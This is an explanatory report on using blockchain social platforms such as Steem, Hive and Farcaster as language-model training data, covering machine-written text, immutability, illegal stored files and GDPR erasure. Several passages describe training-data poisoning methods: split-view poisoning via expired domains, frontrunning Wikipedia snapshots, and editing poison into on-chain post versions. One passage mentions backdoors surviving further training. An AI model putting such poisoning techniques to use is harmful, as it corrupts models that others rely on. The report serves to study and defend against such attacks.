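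For a developer of a small specialist model, machine-written posts are more like the one-off mixture that Dohmatob and colleagues studied. They may even help if the chatbot that wrote them is better than the model being trained. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, small models learned to write simple stories from a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced. But good prose doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge, and a chatbot asked to praise a new coin may know nothing about it.

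### How much text do machines write?

Estimates of how much text is machine-written depend on detectors, which are classifiers trained to tell human writing from machine writing. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a detector called OSM-Det on the blogging site Medium, the question-and-answer site Quora, and Reddit, and reports how often the detector wrongly flags human text on each site. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of machine-written text on Reddit, summarises the resulting estimates as roughly 40 percent for Medium and Quora and 2.5 percent for Reddit.

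A flagged share includes some human posts and misses some machine-written ones. The standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of machine-written posts that the detector catches. The table gives results for a rate of 100 percent and for an assumed rate of 80 percent.

| Site | Flagged | False-positive rate | True share if the detector catches everything | True share if it catches 80% |
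|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40% | 1.82% | 39% | 49% |
| Quora | 40% | 1.36% | 39% | 49% |
| Reddit | 2.5% | 1.70% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

False positives hardly affect the estimates for Medium and Quora, but they could account for most of the flagged posts on Reddit. The Reddit data end in July 2024, and both writing habits and chatbots have changed since. *Machines in the Crowd?* also cites an estimate, made with the detector GPTZero, that machines may have written more than 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles.

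None of these figures can be used as an estimate for Steemit, Hive or Farcaster, because sites can differ as much as Quora and Reddit do. The rise on Quora may also partly reflect the 2023 launch of its chatbot service, Poe. The 2019 count of posting bots on Steemit covers accounts rather than the share of text that is machine-written. A new measurement on Farcaster would be difficult because very short replies give a detector little text to analyze.

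### A site for machines

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site launched in January 2026, is close to the extreme case of a platform written entirely by machines. AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own, write the posts and comments and cast the votes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the site has more than two million registered agents and that no humans take part.

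That last claim is doubtful. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites a report in which the security company Wiz calls Moltbook a social network "any human can control". People also give the agents instructions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is social or mostly a performance.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research finding that the top 10 percent of posts on Moltbook received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. A builder who selected posts by votes would therefore get a small share of the site's posts, chosen largely by the same kinds of models that wrote them. Such votes are unlikely to supply the outside knowledge that made checking useful in Yi and colleagues' experiments. The Moltbook studies cover agent behavior, so they don't establish whether a model trained on the posts would collapse.

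### The value of an old date

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a natural cut-off for model builders who want human text. From January to November of that year, the detector OSM-Det flagged about 1.3 percent of Reddit posts as machine-written. This was below its false-positive rate, so Reddit probably had almost no machine-written text then. Shumailov and colleagues argue that text collected before the mass use of language models will become more valuable, giving an advantage to companies that gathered it early.

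The date on an ordinary web page is weak evidence of when the text was written, because the owner can change the date or the text. On a blockchain, the links between blocks would reveal any attempt to insert a chatbot's essay among posts from 2019. A signature alone is not enough, since an author can sign a message with a false date.

An old date doesn't guarantee that a human wrote a post. Steemit had template bots years before ChatGPT, and language models such as GPT-2 also came before it. An old date doesn't guarantee quality either, because people were already buying and selling many votes by 2018. A cut-off date mainly excludes the large volume of fluent, easily generated text that came later.

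The cut-off is also more useful on some platforms than on others. Steemit has more than six years of posts from before it, but Farcaster opened to the public in 2023, so almost everything there is too recent. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies already hold large collections of older human text, so developers of general-purpose models may gain little even from Steemit. Developers of specialist cryptocurrency models have fewer alternatives, but a model trained only on old posts would have no information about projects launched since.

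Old posts can also help a builder judge new ones. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated. A platform's older posts can serve as a comparison because they are mostly human-written and come from the same kind of community. Suppose a detector flags 3 percent of a platform's posts from 2021 and 20 percent of those from 2026. If nearly all the 2021 posts are human-written, the detector's false-positive rate is about 3 percent. The machine-written share in 2026 is then about 18 percent if the detector catches every machine-written post, or 22 percent if it catches 80 percent of them. The builder should first remove posts by known template bots from the 2021 sample, because the detector may be right to flag them.

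## Records that cannot be deleted

The links between blocks make an old post's date trustworthy, and they also prevent anyone from removing the post unnoticed. The effect on training data depends on what "permanent" means on each platform, which isn't always what users expect.

### What happens when someone deletes a post

On Steem, editing a post adds a new version without removing the old one. *Steem is immutable*, one user's warning to others, gives the example of a post whose original text is in block 3,898,845 and whose latest version is in block 3,899,699. Steemit's website shows only the latest version, but anyone with a full copy of the chain can read both.

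Deletion works similarly. In the discussion under *Steemit Delete Proposal*, one participant explained that deleted data would stay on the blockchain: "we are just labeling it and figuring out what to display".

Hive inherited this design. Its software has a delete operation, and according to the test cases in *Tests*, a page in its code repository, trying to vote for a deleted post should produce an error. But old versions are easy to find. When unbiasedwriter asked *Can I see old versions of articles posted on HIVE?*, someone recommended a public website that shows a post's edit history. As ausbitbank (2020) pointed out in *Hive.blog FAQ*, Hive.blog is only one of many sites that read from and write to the same chain, so hiding a post on one site doesn't hide it on the others.

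Anyone who builds a dataset from a copy of the chain may train on poisoned old versions of posts. An attacker can publish a poisoned post and replace it with a harmless one a minute later. Readers see the harmless version and have no reason to downvote it, but a builder who extracts every version will also train on the poisoned one. Using only the latest version avoids this problem, but an attacker can then wait until a harmless post has earned votes and edit poison into it. The builder can look for both tricks by comparing versions, since the chain records when each one appeared.

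When a Farcaster user deletes a post, the network removes the contents and leaves a "tombstone", a marker showing that a message existed, according to Farcaster's *Messages*. An account whose storage rent expires may lose all its messages after a 30-day grace period. An account also loses its oldest posts when it exceeds its storage allowance, which is 5,000 posts per unit of storage according to *Messages* and 100 according to Neynar's documentation. The lower figure is probably more recent, because *Messages* still lists the old $7 fee.

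Copies of posts kept outside the network can outlast the originals. *on cast storage* mentions a handful of people who maintain public databases of Farcaster posts, and only some of them remove what the network has dropped. Farcaster's own copying software has separate fields for when a message was deleted, dropped for lack of space, or withdrawn because its author cancelled an app's key. A builder who uses this software can respect deletions, but someone who downloads a stranger's old database may not know about them.

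Storage networks such as Arweave sell permanent storage. A user pays once to store a file, and part of the payment is meant to fund storage indefinitely. Permanence depends on economics as well as technology, because a file survives only while enough operators find it worth keeping.

### Files hidden in Bitcoin payments

Permanent records cause the most trouble when someone stores illegal material in them. For *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Arbitrary Blockchain Content on Bitcoin* (2018), Matzutt, Hiller and colleagues searched Bitcoin's entire blockchain as of 31 August 2017, about 251 million transactions.

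Bitcoin is designed for payments, but its OP_RETURN feature lets people attach short notes, which at the time could hold 80 bytes. To store something longer, people replaced the recipients' addresses in ordinary payments with pieces of a file. This makes the money unspendable, because nobody has the key to a made-up address, but the network can't distinguish such an address from a real one.

Because destroyed money can't be spent, the researchers searched for the files by ignoring payments that a recipient had later spent. They then looked for addresses made up of at least 90 percent printable characters. They also wrote decoders for four services that insert files into Bitcoin. To catch files from unknown services, they flagged transactions with at least 50 unspent payments of the same tiny amount.

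About 1.4 percent of transactions contained non-financial data, mostly short notes and messages from miners, who assemble Bitcoin's blocks. The data totaled 118.53 mebibytes, less than 0.1 percent of the blockchain's size. Matzutt and colleagues extracted 1,557 readable files, plus 59 from the flagged transactions. Of the total, 87 percent were text and 9 percent were images. The researchers then checked the files by hand for objectionable material.

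| Type of content | What they found |
|---|---|
| Copyright violations | Seven files, including the text of a book, two leaked cryptographic keys and code for breaking DVD copy protection |
| Privacy violations | At least two cases of doxing (publishing someone's personal details), with addresses, bank accounts and passwords |
| Politically sensitive material | Leaked US diplomatic cables and a news article about the 2014 protests in Hong Kong |
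| Sexual content | At least eight files, including two lists with 274 links to child sexual abuse material |
| Malware | None, though one harmless script tested websites for a security flaw |

Matzutt and colleagues argued that having a copy of the blockchain could become illegal. Laws in the United States, England and Ireland, for example, cover data that someone can convert into an illegal image. The researchers acknowledged that no court had ruled on this, and they couldn't verify a claim that one image in the blockchain showed child abuse. Their argument is stronger for images than for links. Bitcoin was still running nine years later, so the legal risk hasn't stopped the network, but some copies could still be illegal.

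These counts can't be used to estimate how much illegal material is on Steem or Hive, where users can store text directly. But a developer who copies either chain faces a similar risk, because the copy already contains whatever people have posted by the time any quality filter runs. A web archive can contain illegal pages too, but its operator can remove them from later downloads.

### Bitcoin's split over stored data

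In October 2025, a new version of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running a Bitcoin node, effectively removed its default 83-byte limit on OP_RETURN data. Supporters of the change said miners were already accepting longer data for high fees, and that people who couldn't use OP_RETURN would store data in ways that burdened the network more. Opponents feared spam and illegal files. They proposed BIP-110, a one-year rule that would restore the 83-byte limit and cap certain other data fields at 256 bytes, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026).

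Luke Dashjr, one of the rule's supporters, argued that permanent data competes with payments for space and burdens everyone who runs a node. Critics thought Bitcoin should accept any valid transaction that pays its fee. One developer challenged the proposal by storing an image without using OP_RETURN or two of the other disputed features. This was not surprising, because Matzutt and colleagues had already found many files in ordinary payments.

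BIP-110 needed support from 55 percent of the blocks in a two-week period and got 2.53 percent, or 51 of 2,016. On 8 August 2026, nodes running BIP-110 began rejecting blocks that didn't signal support, which split the chain. In *BIP 110*, Murch (2026) told other developers that by the next day the nodes' branch had gained two blocks while the main chain had gained 134, and that the branch's only miner had stopped. Greg Tonoski, who was still running one of the nodes, objected that an estimated 18,000 remained. But nodes can only reject blocks, so their branch can't grow without miners.

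BIP-110 would have restricted only new data. Removing old data would be harder, because operators would have to agree on the change and then replace their existing copies. Agreement might be easier to reach on Steem and Hive, because a small elected group produces their blocks. But that group could not erase copies that other people had already made.

Newer blockchain designs could allow limited deletion. Matzutt and colleagues describe a special fingerprint that lets the holders of a secret key change an old entry without breaking the link to the next block. Users then have to trust whoever holds the key, so some designs have the network vote on changes instead. These designs might suit a new posting platform, but they don't help with what is already on Steem, Hive or Bitcoin.

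### Would fixed text prevent poisoning?

Permanence protects a dataset from some attacks. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two such attacks, which exploit changes to web pages.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes a page after a dataset's maintainers have checked it. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the about 400 million images in LAION-400M for $60 a year. Researchers who bought some expired domains estimated that in six months they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets they studied. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

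In a simulation of the attack, replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M (0.00025 percent of the dataset) caused a model trained on that copy to misclassify a chosen image as the attacker wanted 60 percent of the time.

The remedy is to publish a fingerprint of each image and discard any download that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers warned them. It catches every later change, but it also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals.

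A builder who copies posts directly from Steem or Hive gets this protection without losing any text, because the original post never changes. It doesn't cover images that a post only links to, or a website's display of the post. If an image is on an ordinary web server, someone can still buy the domain after it expires and replace the image.

The other attack, frontrunning, exploits the delay before moderators correct a page. English Wikipedia released snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when the software would copy an article, then insert false text just before. Even if an editor soon reverted the change, the snapshot would keep it.

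Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles this way. The median for other languages was 8.2 percent. They made no edits and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

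An attacker on Steem or Hive doesn't need to time a bad post, because it stays in every later copy of the chain and nobody else can revert it. Other users can still downvote it or reply with a correction, and a website can add a warning similar to Farcaster's spam labels. A builder who waits before using new posts can consider these signals.

Wikipedia also keeps reverted edits in its page histories. The main difference is that a builder who downloads its current articles gets most corrections automatically, while one who copies a blockchain gets the bad post unless they look for warnings and act on them.

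Carlini and colleagues say Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare pages with and no trusted curator who can spot malicious changes. A blockchain provides a trusted original but no curator. It can prove that a post hasn't changed since publication, but that helps little if the author wrote the post as poison.

### The case for training on open ledgers

People who defend permanent records usually talk about accountability and censorship, not training data. *Steem is immutable* praises the fact that nobody would need screenshots to prove what someone had written, but also warns that people might reveal things by accident. Matzutt and colleagues mention historical archives, services that prove a document existed on a certain date, and protection for whistleblowers. Several of these advantages would also be useful to people who train models.

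Anyone can copy Hive's data without negotiating with a company. A student can download it on the same terms as a large laboratory, whereas Reddit has sold access to its posts to Google and OpenAI. This matters most to small developers, who are least able to pay for a replacement if a platform closes its data. A developer who can copy a post may still lack legal permission to use it, because its author may hold the copyright or may have plagiarised it from someone who does.

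An immutable record also makes experiments easier to repeat. If a team reports that it used Hive up to a particular block, another team can get exactly the same posts, votes and payments years later. This isn't possible with a dataset of web addresses, or with Farcaster, which drops old posts.

On Steem and Hive, the blocks show when each post was published, which makes a cut-off date before ChatGPT's release useful. Farcaster's timestamps are much weaker evidence. The network rejects dates more than 15 minutes in the future, but *Messages* warns that users can backdate posts as they please.

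Every post carries a signature. If a builder discovers that an account has been planting false text, they can remove everything signed with that account's keys and work out which earlier versions of the dataset included it. An ordinary web crawl rarely identifies authors so reliably. But an attacker can spread the posts over many Sybil accounts, and the signatures won't link those accounts to each other.

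These are good reasons to use an open ledger for research, especially on how poisoning or paid posting works, because other people can check the results. They are weaker reasons to include one in a large commercial corpus, because the posts would add little text and bring the problems of paid posting.

### The right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many cases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, issued draft guidance on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version in July 2026.

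The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) reject technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. An organisation has to plan for erasure before it puts anything on a blockchain. If it hasn't, compliance may require deleting the whole chain. Using pseudonyms doesn't avoid the problem, because the board treats a public key as personal data when someone could reasonably use it to identify a person.

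The board recommends keeping personal data off the blockchain wherever possible. An organisation can store the data on its own computers and put only a protected fingerprint of it on the blockchain. If the organisation later deletes the data and the secret used to make the fingerprint, the fingerprint should no longer identify anyone. The organisation could also put encrypted data on the blockchain and delete the key on request, though the board warns that someone may eventually break the encryption.

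These methods don't suit Hive or Steem as they work now, because both store posts on the chain as public plain text. A new platform could keep its posts elsewhere and put only fingerprints on the chain. This would allow deletion while preserving proof of when a post appeared, but the chain would no longer hold a complete copy of the text.

The guidelines allow an organisation to publish identifiable data permanently if the purpose justifies it and a formal assessment finds that the organisation has dealt with the risks. A platform might argue that public debate is such a purpose. That argument would be harder to make for a post containing a stranger's address.

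It is also unclear who would have to answer a request for erasure. According to the EDPB, people who only check whether transactions meet technical rules might not be responsible for the data, but they may be if they influence why and how the network processes it, for instance by deciding on a fork. The EDPB strongly encourages node operators in that position to form a legal entity. On Hive, the elected block producers could be in that position, and a website that submits users' posts might be responsible for its own part of the processing. Someone who wants a post erased may therefore have to contact several people who use pseudonyms and live in different countries.

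For inaccurate data, the board sometimes accepts a later entry that cancels an earlier one, even though the earlier one remains visible. This is similar to labelling a false post, but a label isn't enough where the law requires erasure.

One response to the guidelines, *Statement on EDPB Guidelines 02/2025*, objects that discouraging personal data on blockchains interferes with private uses such as proving when a document was written or managing one's own digital identity. Others complained that the guidelines "ban public blockchains". The EDPB (2026) classed this in its consultation report as a general opinion unrelated to the substance of the guidelines. "Ban" is too strong, since the guidelines allow public blockchains where public access is necessary, but they do tell organisations to favour blockchains that restrict who can take part, unless they have well-documented reasons not to.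 A permissionless posting platform can't restrict who takes part without becoming a different kind of platform.

### Erasing text from a model

The blockchain guidelines don't address models that have already trained on a post. The European Data Protection Board announced the guidelines alongside separate ones on web scraping for generative AI, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

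Deleting a post from a training set is fairly easy, but it affects only future models. The operator of an existing chatbot can block answers about a particular person. Like hiding a post on Steemit's website, this stops users from seeing the information, but it may still be in the model's weights.

Retraining the model from scratch without the post would remove its influence completely, at roughly the cost of the original training. Machine unlearning is cheaper and adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text. It is hard to check that unlearning worked, because a model that does not output a phone number in response to one question may still output it in response to another. In the backdoor experiments, further training suppressed some planted behaviours but not others, which is a reason for caution about unlearning.

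Models mostly memorise text that appears many times, so many posts will leave nothing recognisable in the model to erase. For example, a model is less likely to memorise someone's address if it appears in only one post. But Steem posts from before the split also exist on Hive, so deduplicating the training data is useful for privacy as well as quality.

Every new copy of the chain brings back the posts that developers have agreed to erase, so they need to keep a list of excluded posts and apply it before each training run. If the list consists of fingerprints, developers may have to protect it too, since the EDPB considers a fingerprint of personal data to be personal data.

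Signatures could make some removal requests easier to handle. An author can prove that a post is theirs by signing the request with the same key, and the developer can then use that key to find their other posts. This doesn't help a victim of doxing, who never had the key used to sign the post and would have to ask every developer who copied the chain.
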